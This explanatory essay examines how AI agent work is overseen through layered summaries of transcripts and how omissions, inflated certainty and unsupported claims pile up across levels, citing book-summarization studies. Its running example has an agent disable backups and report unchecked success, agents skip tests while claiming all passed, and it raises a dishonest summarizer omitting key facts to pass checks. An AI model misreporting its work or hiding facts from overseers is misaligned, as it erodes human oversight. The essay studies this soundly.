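# How errors build up when AI work is overseen through summaries of summaries

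## Why would anyone oversee AI work through summaries of summaries?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by acting through software. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web and often hands parts of the job to other agents. Each run leaves a *transcript*, a log of the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The *overseer* is the person who has to find out from the transcripts what the agents did and decide what to do about it. When there are more transcripts than the overseer can read, one option is to have AI models summarize each transcript, then summarize the summaries, and so on until there is a single report, which is nearly all the overseer reads.

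### More text than anyone can read

Agent transcripts have become very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about a tool for reading transcripts, describes evaluations in which agents produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). In the paper's worked example, an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning manuscript. A single run came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from 79 sub-agents that the main agent set to work. Each sub-agent's share averaged roughly 110,000 words, the length of a full novel.

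The number of agents is growing too. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's engineers, that the company merged roughly 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently put about 10,000 agents on a single problem. Davenport thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. That estimate is an opinion, but a person could keep track of all 10,000 only if it were too low by a factor of a thousand. Investigators face the same problem after something goes wrong. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and delegated much of the work to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

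Human reading speed, meanwhile, stays the same. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Speed reading doesn't solve the problem, since earlier work that Brysbaert cites found that nobody can pass 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Logs full of commands and error messages are probably slower to read than the prose in those studies.

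People already skip most of the work that AI agents produce. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who oversee agents mainly by spot checks and rules of thumb. Reading everything would be impractical, and a comparison with layered summaries should not assume that it would catch every error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who checked a long display of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

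### From a thousand logs to one report

A *summary tree* turns many logs into one report. Models summarize pieces of the *source record*, which is the original material, then summarize groups of those summaries, and repeat until one report is left. Each summarizing step between the source record and the final report is a *level*. The *fan-in* is the number of summaries that go into one summary at the next level, and the *compression ratio* is the length of a summarizer's input divided by the length of its output.

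Short trees of this kind are already common. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes a sub-agent that may work through tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to the agent in charge. If the agent in charge then writes up its sub-agents' findings for a person, the tree has two levels, though the person may never have thought of it as a tree.

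Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each leaves a log of 100,000 words, close to the average for the sub-agents in the research run above. A model cuts each log to 1,000 words. Other models then merge the summaries ten at a time, always into 1,000 words, so 1,000 summaries become 100, then 10, then 1. A fact in a log goes through four rounds of summarizing to reach the top report.

| Stage | Number of texts | Total words | Reading time at 240 words a minute | Words available per log |
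|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | about 6,900 hours | 100,000 |
| After level 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 69 hours | 1,000 |
| After level 2 | 100 | 100,000 | about 7 hours | 100 |
| After level 3 | 10 | 10,000 | about 42 minutes | 10 |
| After level 4 | 1 | 1,000 | about 4 minutes | 1 |

Reading the logs would take one person about three and a half years of full-time work, while reading the top report takes about four minutes. Even at 300 words a minute, the fast end of Brysbaert's usual range, the logs would take about 5,600 hours. At 175 words a minute, the slow end, they would take about 9,500.

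The last column shows how much the summaries compress the logs. The compression ratio is 100 at the first level and 10 at each of the other three, for a total of 100,000, so an equal share of the top summary is one word per log. Changing the tree's shape would not reduce this total. Merging about 32 summaries at a time would cut the tree to three levels, but each merge would then have to compress its input 32-fold instead of tenfold. As long as every summary has the same length, a merge's compression ratio equals its fan-in (the number of summaries it combines), so a tree with fewer levels has to compress more at each merge.

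### Two things to find in the logs

Suppose the logs contain two things that the overseer would want to know.

During maintenance work, one agent switched off the company's backups and never switched them back on. The only evidence is a line or two in one of 1,000 logs. This is a *single-item fact*, meaning a very important fact that appears in only one place. If the summary of that log leaves it out, nobody can recover it from the other summaries.

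In addition, 60 of the agents each skipped a minor test. This is trivial in any one log, and a sensible person summarizing that log in 1,000 words might well leave it out. But across the whole set, 6% of the agents took the same shortcut, which could point to a flaw in their instructions or training. This is a *widespread pattern*, a tendency visible only across many logs, each of which shows a little of it. Ten logs contain 0.6 of these skipped tests on average, so when a model merges ten summaries, its input will usually include one case or none, even if every summary kept the detail.

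Summaries can fail the overseer through omission or distortion. An *omission* is something the reader at the top needed that a summary left out. Summaries have to leave out almost everything in the logs, and most of it should go, so only the loss of needed information counts. A *distortion* is a statement in a summary that its source does not support, including one that changes the emphasis or drops a doubt. For example, it is a distortion to say that the agent "briefly paused" the backups when the log shows it switched them off, or that "all tests passed" when the log reads "all the tests I ran passed".

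Omissions are often harder to spot from a summary alone. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had annotators read AI-written summaries of books, without the books, and mark whatever confused them. The most common problems were gaps: a character whom the summary never explains, an event with its key details missing, an action without a motive. A careful reader can notice gaps like these because the summary mentions something it doesn't explain. But a summary that leaves out a line about backups still reads well, so the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

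### Rolling summaries, samples and alarms

A *rolling summary* also compresses repeatedly, but in a line instead of a tree. A model keeps one summary and rewrites it each time new material arrives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule as a formula, here slightly simplified:

S(t+1) = Summarize[S(t) + e(t)]

where S(t) is the summary so far and e(t) is the new material. Agents use this on themselves. When an agent's working history nears the limit of what the model can take in, a model replaces the history with a summary and the agent carries on from there, a step called *compaction*. The main agent in the research run of Pilditch and colleagues went through it eight times.

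If a model kept one rolling summary of the 1,000 logs, a fact from the first log would go through 1,000 rewrites and a fact from the last log would go through only one. In the tree, every fact goes through four. But Chang and colleagues point out that a tree summarizes later parts of a book without knowledge of what came before, while a rolling summary keeps the earlier context. With agent logs, that context would matter if the agent in log 400 repaired something that the agent in log 12 had broken.

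Sampling compresses nothing, because the overseer picks some logs at random and reads them in full. Reading thirty logs from the example would take about 208 hours. The sample would have about an 85% chance of including at least one of the skipped tests, and a 3% chance of including the log with the backups. Sampling is therefore a decent way to find widespread patterns but a poor way to find a fact that appears in only one log, however careful the reader. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends summarizing and clustering tools for the reviewers' daily work. It also recommends that reviewers occasionally take a sample of completed jobs and reconstruct what happened, to test the review process itself.

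An alarm alerts a person when a set condition is met. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes systems that require human review before certain predefined actions and can also start a manual review when they detect unusual behavior or mounting cost. A rule against disabling backups would have caught the agent as it disabled them, if somebody had thought to write the rule. A rule against skipping minor tests would have set off the alarm 60 times, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review gets worse when requests for approval come too often. An alarm also can't tell the overseer what the other agents were doing. People use summaries to learn that, and to find problems that nobody thought of in advance.

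### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from two 2018 proposals for training AI systems on tasks too large for a person to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce such combined answers by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round. Nobody has to read all of a hundred-page design document, for example, because the splitting can continue until each subquestion depends only on isolated facts. The experiments covered five toy algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program doing the splitting, so they could not show whether people can split real tasks this way. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable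 agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which an assistant that has learned an easier task helps the user evaluate an agent that is learning a harder one. The assistant might help by "summarizing large quantities of data"; a user judging an AI-written fantasy novel, for example, could get a summary of the plot and notes on the characters. The paper compares the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate the people below them, all the way up to the chief executive. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, later applied both ideas to whole novels, and OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) gave the practical reason that people can judge a summary of a book much faster from summaries of its parts than from the book.

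A summary tree over agent logs splits up the work as these proposals do, but without a question to guide it. In iterated amplification, the person at the top asks a question, and the work is split into pieces that help answer it. In the company's tree, nobody has asked about backups, so the model summarizing the one log that matters has to pick out the important line before it's clear what the overseer will need. Three more models then have to keep that line while discarding nine-tenths of what they receive.

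Leike and colleagues listed as an important open question "whether errors accumulate", meaning whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes at the next stage or designers can build the process so that it dampens them. In a summary tree, this can be measured by the *survival rate*, the chance that an important fact in a summarizer's input is still there, correctly stated, in its output. The overseer's four minutes' worth of text contains no mention of trouble. How high must the survival rate be at each of the four levels for that to be good evidence that the backups are on?

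## How can the top report be wrong when every summary below it looks acceptable?

Suppose log 437 comes from the agent that switched off the backups. The agent disabled the nightly backup job before moving a database, and afterwards wrote that the job may have restarted with the server. It never checked, and the job had not restarted. The table shows one way this line and the 60 skipped tests could be summarized at each level of the tree. The wording is invented.

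| Stage | The backups | The skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log | "Disabled nightly backups for the move. They may have restarted with the server. Not checked." | "Skipped the date-format test, looks unrelated. All the tests I ran passed." |
| Level 1 | "Moved the database. Backups were off during the move and may have restarted with the server." | "Fixed the invoice bug. All the tests run passed." |
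| Level 2 | "Database moved. Backups restarted with the server." | "Ten fixes finished. All tests passed." |
| Level 3 | "Storage work finished, backups running." | "The agents tested their fixes, and all tests passed." |
| Level 4 | "Maintenance finished without putting data at risk." | "Agents tested their work." |

Each row is a fairly small step from the one above it. A strict checker would object to level 2, which changed "may have restarted" to "restarted" and dropped "run" from "all the tests run". The checker might also object to level 4, which adds a claim about risk. Level 3 is false, but it is still a faithful summary of level 2, because backups that have restarted are running.

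### What can go wrong on the way up

The level 2 summary might not mention the backups at all. The model there has about 100 words for each job. If the other nine summaries describe a security hole, a customer outage and a late release, the model can reasonably cut a backup job that has probably restarted. The merged summary then reads "one agent completed routine storage maintenance", which is true. The line about the backups may have been the most important one in log 437, but the model now has to weigh it against the most important lines from nine other logs.

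The skipped tests disappear for a different reason. A summarizer at either of the first two levels usually sees at most one case. About six cases would come together at level 3, where a merge covers 100 logs, but only if two summarizers in a row had kept a detail that neither had any reason to keep. Even then, a later summary might lose the count by changing "94 of the 100 agents ran every test" to "the agents ran every test". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models most often broadened claims this way, by replacing a statement about quantity with a general one.

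A model can also misread a passage when the text that explains it is somewhere else. Software teams often call an automatic overnight test version "the nightly". If log 437 had said only "turned off the nightly for the move", its summarizer could easily have written that the agent paused some test builds. Wu and colleagues saw a model make this kind of mistake with a novel, turning a request for a character's hand in a dance into a marriage proposal. Misreadings may also take a while to notice. In one set of failed agent runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of 8.5 steps between a misread observation and the visible failure, compared with 5 for a fabricated fact. Those medians come from only 10 and 25 cases.

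*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has better measurements of how "may have" becomes "did". Five language models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. Depending on the model and task, 12.5% to 75% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own versions of the radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. The scientific sentences didn't show this build-up, since most of the change came in the first rewrite. The exact rates deserve some caution, because human judges agreed only weakly with one another about which text was more certain.

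Nothing in the logs supports Level 4's reassurance about risk. Unsupported additions like this seem to be the usual kind of false statement in summaries. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorted the faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts and found that 95% were statements without support in the source. Summaries of agent logs have a further reason to contain reassuring additions. METR's investigators found that their AI analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and worried that the resulting summaries were too charitable. The agent in log 437 thought it had done its job, and a summarizer that adopted its perspective could report the same.

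Finally, a merge can combine details from different logs in a misleading way. Suppose the agent in log 431 paused the backups of another database, restarted them and checked that they were working. A merged summary could then read "agents paused backups for two database moves and confirmed that they restarted". Every detail in that sentence comes from a log, but the confirmation applies to only one of the moves. Such mix-ups were rare in the book summaries, where only 5% of the errors misstated something in the source. Nearly all of those got a relation wrong or named the wrong person or thing.

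Merging separate documents may be harder than summarizing one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three systems in which AI agents search the web and write reports. In two of them, the summarizing component handled one page at a time and made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of its sampled sentences. In the third, it summarized several pages at once and made mistakes in 62%. The components used different models, so merging probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

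### Why every check can pass

Some of these changes are errors that a careful check would catch where they happen. The trouble is what the levels above do with them. The argument goes like this:

1. Each summarizer sees only its input, which above level 1 consists of other summaries.
2. Whoever checks a summary compares it with that same input.
3. So if the input contains a false statement, a summary that repeats it faithfully passes the check.
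4. And if the input lacks an important fact, the check can't show that the fact is missing.

So one bad step low in the tree is enough to mislead the overseer, even if every later summary is perfect by its own standard. If the bad step was a defensible cut, a checker may find no summary in the tree to reject.

Hirsch and colleagues traced a real case in which a search tool's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases, a commitment that appeared on none of the pages the tool had retrieved. A second agent repeated the claim and attached the addresses of those pages. A third put it into the final report in more general words. Both later agents passed a check against their own inputs, but the reader got a fabricated claim with citations to real articles. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis jobs, calls this a "cascade error",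 meaning a step that is reasonable given its inputs but wrong because those inputs were wrong. Compression can also make a falsehood harder to spot. In another of the traced cases, an agent invented a detailed procedure for a cloud service, including commands that don't exist. The next agent reduced it to a vague line that contained nothing a reader could try out.

In that study, final reports often inherited few of their errors from lower summaries. The last agent in the chain introduced 84.7% of the final-report errors in one system, about half in another and all of them in the third. Summarizing removes errors along with everything else, so many mistakes made lower down never reach the reader. But these figures probably understate how many errors were inherited. Most of the errors in the first two systems were faulty or missing citations rather than false statements, and the tracing starts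 at the final report and stops at the first failure. An inherited false statement that gained a new citation mistake at the top therefore counts against the last agent.

Showing each summarizer only its input is a design choice. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the book when the summaries were contradictory or confusing, but decided against it, mainly because their models could take in so little text at once. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, gave the merging model passages from the source along with the summaries. In the one book they checked by hand, the share of correct claims rose from 59% to 73%. But the passages at each level came from those selected at the level below, so a line left out of the first selection could not return. A merging model with access to every log would still open log 437 only if something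 prompted it to.

Checks can also test for more than fidelity. Wu and colleagues asked their labelers whether a summary had omitted anything more important than what it included. This question can catch an omission, but only at the level where it happens. Someone comparing log 437 with its summary could notice that the backups were missing from the summary, but someone checking the level above could not, however diligent. And if the line about backups was cut to make room for material from nine other logs, the checker may agree with the cut.

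Checks for faithfulness alone are weaker still. *SAUCE* (2026), which scores summaries of conversations, reports that when the material contains transcription and translation errors, the summaries become generic but stay accurate, so faithfulness remains high while coverage drops sharply. A summary can also omit the connection between two facts without lowering its faithfulness score.

An omission can also look like good news. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent system that looks for the causes of computer faults by splitting the work among subtasks, or workers. Of 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing, which looked as if they had found nothing. Information can also be lost before the first summary. The system's software had cut a third of all tool results before the model received them, and a log that records only what the model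 received cannot show such a cut.

### Can merging correct errors?

Merging can expose some of these errors because it puts several summaries side by side. If two of them contradict each other, the summarizer has a reason to doubt one. Suppose the agent in log 512 looked for last night's backup and couldn't find it. A summarizer that sees this next to "backups restarted with the server" should question whether the backups did restart.

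Agents do sometimes catch each other's mistakes. In the experiment behind *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), researchers planted false details in teams of agents, for instance by giving a travel-booking agent the wrong destination. Other agents reported the errors, and, as the title has it, the automated judge marked those reports as hallucinations. So correction happens, but a crude check can penalize it. Noticing a problem isn't the same as fixing it, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that one system detected that something had gone wrong in 41% of its failed runs, without responding effectively. (A study of failed runs leaves out the cases where detection did save the day, so this says little about how often correction works.)

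The larger difficulty is that a contradiction can reveal the error only if one exists and someone sees both conflicting statements. Sehgal and colleagues show how much depends on whether the evidence appears in more than one place. When their software cut the faulty process out of every listing, the agent still named it in 15 of 15 runs, because it was the busiest process and appeared in other tables. With a less obvious fault, whose evidence appeared in only one list, the agent identified the cause in 0 of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 without it. These samples are small, and the researchers consider the effect on accuracy an open question. But disabled backups are especially hard to notice, because everything else works until someone needs a backup.

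Even if log 512 does hold the missing half, it is too far from log 437 for an early summary to combine them. When logs are merged ten at a time in order, log 437 goes into the level 3 summary of logs 401 to 500, and log 512 goes into the next one. The two lines meet only at level 4, and only if each has survived three rounds of summarizing. The skipped tests involve no contradiction, because 60 logs all contain the same small detail.

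### What better summarizers would fix

Stronger models should make fewer unsupported additions and fuse fewer details. Hirsch and colleagues found the 0.9% and 14.9% mistake rates for single-page summaries in components doing much the same job, and they attribute the gap to the models. Inflated certainty seems harder to reduce. Belem and colleagues found that when models rewrote findings as news, the smallest Claude model tested changed the certainty in 75% of rewrites and the largest in 56%. Among the GPT models, the largest did no better overall than the smallest, though it inflated certainty less often. Even when models were told to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing, about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty. Newer models aren't always better, either. In the study of generalization bias, summaries by an older Llama model were about 2.6 times as likely as the original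 abstracts to contain overly general conclusions, while those by a newer Llama model were 39 times as likely. Claude models did best in that study.

The other mechanisms come at least partly from the structure. A better model would make better choices about what to keep, and might well rank disabled backups above a late release. It might also mark "the nightly" as ambiguous instead of picking one meaning. But from a single log, it still could not detect that 59 others contain the same skipped test, or explain a phrase whose meaning is recorded only in another log. The top report would also still have only 1,000 words to cover 1,000 logs.

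All of this assumes that summarizers try to report honestly. An honest summarizer leaves out lines that look unimportant, but a dishonest one could leave out the line that matters most and word everything else to survive a check. METR's investigators could not rule this out for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used as an analyst, which had taken part in the incident they were investigating. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have. Honest summarizers higher up would pass on a deliberate falsehood just as they would an accidental one. The rest of this discussion is mostly about honest error, which would remain a problem even if every summarizer in the tree were trustworthy.

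## What did recursive book summarization show about errors building up?

Novels suit this question because they are long enough to need several levels of summarizing, yet a person can read one in full and identify errors in the final summary. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiment in 2021 to test whether people could train a model on a task too big for them to judge directly. Along the way, they found that errors accumulated.

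### Four rounds of summarizing for each novel

The model, a version of GPT-3, had a *context window* of 2,048 tokens, so it could take in about 1,500 words at once. The training books averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then merged these summaries 10 to 13 at a time, which left about 20, and kept merging up to eight at a time until one remained. Each step aimed to shorten its input by a factor of 5 to 10, although the last merge often had less to shorten. Most books needed three levels of merging above the passage summaries. A detail in the novel therefore went through four rounds of summarizing, the same number as the line about backups in log 437.

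The same model wrote the summaries at every level. Along with its input, it received as many of the preceding summaries from that level as would fit, which provided some context from earlier in the story but none from later. The team also got noticeably different summaries of the same book by moving the points where the program divided the text.

Training began with people writing summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared summaries the model had written from the same input and picked the better ones. A second model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to produce summaries that the second model scored highly. The guidelines asked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and told people to mark doubt in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". The model was rewarded for each summary separately. If it cut a clue from an early chapter and the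 final summary turned out to need that clue, training penalized the cut only if a labeler could see from the early chapter alone that the clue mattered.

### The price of judging one step at a time

During training, labelers compared each summary only with its direct input. For a summary of summaries, that input was the earlier summaries, not the book. This saved time, because reading a whole book took a labeler more than 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour. Together, that was over 50 times as long as writing or comparing summaries for a single step.

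Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge how well each summary covered the whole part of the book it represented. They think that doing this and letting labelers consult the book might have reduced the build-up of errors. But it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' job harder.

### Lower ratings for whole books

The team tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received those ratings too, but their average was well above the model's.

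The whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any single step in the tree, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each level. The result is good evidence that step-by-step ratings can make the final summary look better than it is, but much weaker evidence of how much damage each level does. The whole-book raters may have been stricter because they had just spent 12 hours on the novel, whereas people rating a single step saw only a few pages. The experiment also had no summary written in one pass for comparison, because no available model could take in a whole book.

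Some of the final summaries had serious errors. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. *In an Instant* is about a girl, Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. One of the model's summaries said instead that her friend Mo died in the crash, and then had Mo at a wedding, sending someone to ask her mother to dance. The model may have given Finn Mo's name, since labelers reported that it sometimes gave the main character a minor character's name. Mo's death and her appearance at the wedding were only a few lines apart, and the model left both in, so merges shouldn't be relied on to catch contradictions. A summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* turned one brother who dies of an overdose into two brothers who both do. In a report on agents, the same kind of mistake would turn one incident into two.

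A side experiment came closer to measuring how much information is lost at one level of summarizing. The team gave a question-answering model the summaries in place of the original books and film scripts. On a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones, the model scored 21.0 with the summaries from one level below the top, joined end to end, and 18.5 with the final summary. So the last merge lost some of the answers, though some loss was inevitable because the final summary was shorter.

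In a smaller trial, the researchers ran the tree again with a question attached to every step, and told the model to answer it or pass on whatever was relevant. They judged that the top summaries answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary trees. The check was informal, but the difference is large, and it supports the worry that a summary tree loses what the overseer needs because nobody has told the summarizers what to look for. However, this method requires another run through the whole book for every new question, and it can't help an overseer who doesn't think to ask about backups.

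### What a single passage can't show

One summary of *Pride and Prejudice* turned a dance into a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues treat this as a sign of a general weakness of working from local context. Mystery novels have a related problem, because a detail that matters may look trivial until a much later chapter.

Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds up through small hints across a whole book. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can vanish even if it is one of the novel's most prominent. The 60 skipped tests would vanish from the company's logs in the same way. They suggest that a model could learn where to split a text instead of following a fixed rule, but they doubt this would solve everything.

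More training at the upper levels didn't help either. One version of the model was trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the step that merged their summaries. It did about as well on whole books as a version trained on the entire tree. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

The paper's appendix offers several explanations for the disappointing model. Summaries get worse further up the tree, and labelers agreed with one another less when working from incoherent summaries, so the model was learning from noisier feedback. Only about a third of the training tasks came from the lowest level, where most of the summarizing happens. But these explanations don't fully account for the model's worse ratings at every level, including the lowest. The team could not rule out a bug or bad luck, so this failure is weak evidence that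 upper levels are hard to train. More training on the passages generally improved the ratings of the merges above them.

### Merging compared with rolling summaries

By 2023, models could summarize and merge from instructions alone. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 newly published books both by merging and by updating a rolling summary. Their annotators marked 353 confusing spots in the merged summaries and 840 in the rolling ones. When annotators later reviewed marks on books they hadn't worked on, they agreed with about 80%. Per sentence, the rolling summaries had roughly twice as many unexplained people, events and motives. Merging did worse only on contradictions, by a tiny margin.

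The researchers then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of problems in summaries by several models. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found none.

| Model | Passage length in tokens | Merging | Rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

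The two rows for Claude 2 compare short passages with long ones. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, which is about 93 short passages or three long ones, so a rolling summary was updated more than 90 times with short passages and twice with long ones. Fewer updates raised the rolling summaries' score from 78.6 to 90.9. The score for merged summaries hardly changed, although their trees also became much smaller. At least for Claude 2, frequent rewriting made rolling summaries harder to follow, while extra merging did no visible harm.

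These scores measure whether a summary makes sense, not whether it is true. Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 saw the books. When given long passages, Claude 2 left out the entire first generation of a family saga, *A History of Burning*, and no score for clarity would reveal that. The annotators' preferences are also less one-sided than the scores. When they compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the merged one overall in 54% of cases and the rolling one in 44%, but they found the rolling one better for detail 83% of the time. An overseer looking for a single switched-off backup job might well accept some confusing sentences in exchange for more detail.

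### Checking the claims against the books

Finding false statements in a summary requires someone who knows the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so nobody had to read a book for the study. Five models summarized 26 books by the merging method, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim. This took about 11 hours per book, not counting the time spent reading it.

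| Model | Passage length in tokens | Claims faithful to the book | Claims that were false | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 52% |

Most of the remaining claims were partly right. Just five of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries lacked key events. The real omission rates may be higher, because the figures come from free-form comments in which readers did not list every gap.

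The study can't separate the effect of merging from the effect of the model. Most of the books fitted into a single passage for Claude 3 Opus, but Opus was also a different model, so the last row doesn't prove that less merging means fewer errors. GPT-4 had to combine about 60 passages for an average book and GPT-4 Turbo only about two, yet the same share of their claims was faithful, and GPT-4 Turbo drew more complaints about omissions. The study does show that a summary can leave out key events even when there is little or no merging.

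Many of the false claims were subtle. One summary described a character as under pressure from his father to join the family business, when in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job. By the researchers' count, half the false claims took indirect reasoning to refute, so a checker could not just look up a contradicting sentence. Their best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, scored 95.5 out of 100 at recognizing faithful claims but only 58.2 at recognizing false ones. For false claims, this score, called F1, combines how many of them a checker catches with how often the claims it flags are actually false. GPT-4 Turbo, given only a few passages that shared words with the claim, scored 24.9 on the false ones.

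Ou and Lapata's remedy was to use source passages when merging summaries. They tested it with Llama 3.1 models on 194 recent books and 151 sets of US court documents. Some versions added the passages to the lower summaries, and others used the passages instead of those summaries. An automatic score measured how well the facts in each final summary matched those in an expert's summary. The table gives the larger model's results for books, using the best of three ways to select passages. The last column comes from the one book that the researchers checked by hand.

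| Method | Match with expert summaries, 0 to 100 | Correct claims, one book |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one pass, cut off if too long | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging summaries together with passages | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Merging passages alone | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Adding passages improved the score modestly, but the gain depended on how the passages were selected. When the model chose passages by citing them in its own summaries, the score fell to 40.8, below plain merging. The gain on the court documents was similarly small, from 48.2 with plain merging to 49.7 with the method in the third row. The whole improvement in the hand check could come from only three claims, since its percentages would fit 16 correct claims out of 22 against 13 out of 22.

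The last row shows that verbatim extracts can be less safe to rely on than summaries, even though they haven't been reworded. An extract covers one scene, often casual dialogue or description, while a summary of the same length covers several events. Merging extracts alone therefore lost much of the story, and in the hand-checked book it also produced the most unsupported claims. Two automatic measures of faithfulness to the source nevertheless rated this method above plain merging, so a team that relied on them would have picked the worst of the four methods.

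### What longer context windows changed

In 2026, a whole novel fits into one prompt. The 150 novels studied in *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) average 147,000 tokens, and the longest has 488,000. Wu and colleagues' program would have cut a novel of average length into about 245 passages, whereas each of the nine models in the newer study could process it in one prompt. Merging summaries is now optional for most books, though *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used merging and rolling summaries for books that exceed a model's context window.

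Reading a whole book in one pass avoids errors in merging summaries, but models still cover the book unevenly. Hicke and colleagues matched each sentence of the models' summaries and of Wikipedia's plot summaries to the chapters it described. The models put more emphasis on the ends of the novels than the human writers did. The models tested included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to older models. Kim and colleagues had seen it in at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries two years earlier, though the 2021 model had emphasized early material instead. Wikipedia's summaries are not a definitive guide to what matters in a novel, and Hicke and colleagues did not check whether the models' summaries were true. Still, if a model reads many logs in one prompt, whether its summary includes a fact may depend on where that fact's log appears in the prompt.

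In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory, given only the title and author. AI judges then decided which summary was more complete. For most books they chose the summary made from the full text, often by a wide margin. But for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book at around 600,000 tokens, some combinations of model and judge strongly favored the summary from memory. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the middle when they read the whole book.

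Memory also makes tests on famous books too easy, because a model can fill gaps in its reading with what it already knows. When Wu and colleagues gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, the summary still called the villain Voldemort. A model has no such memory of new agent logs, so results on famous books probably overstate how well it would summarize the logs.

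Longer windows also allow a model to check a summary against the entire source. *LongNovel* (2026) tested this with summaries of texts from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half the summaries contained errors, many of which the researchers had planted, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 75.5% on the shortest texts to 67% on the longest, and GPT-5.2's fell from 78.5% to 74%, while DeepSeek-v4-flash's rose from 78.5% to 83%. There were only 100 summaries at the longest length, so changes of a few points could be chance. The better scores are clearly above guessing, but a checker that accurate would still let many faulty summaries through or reject many good ones.

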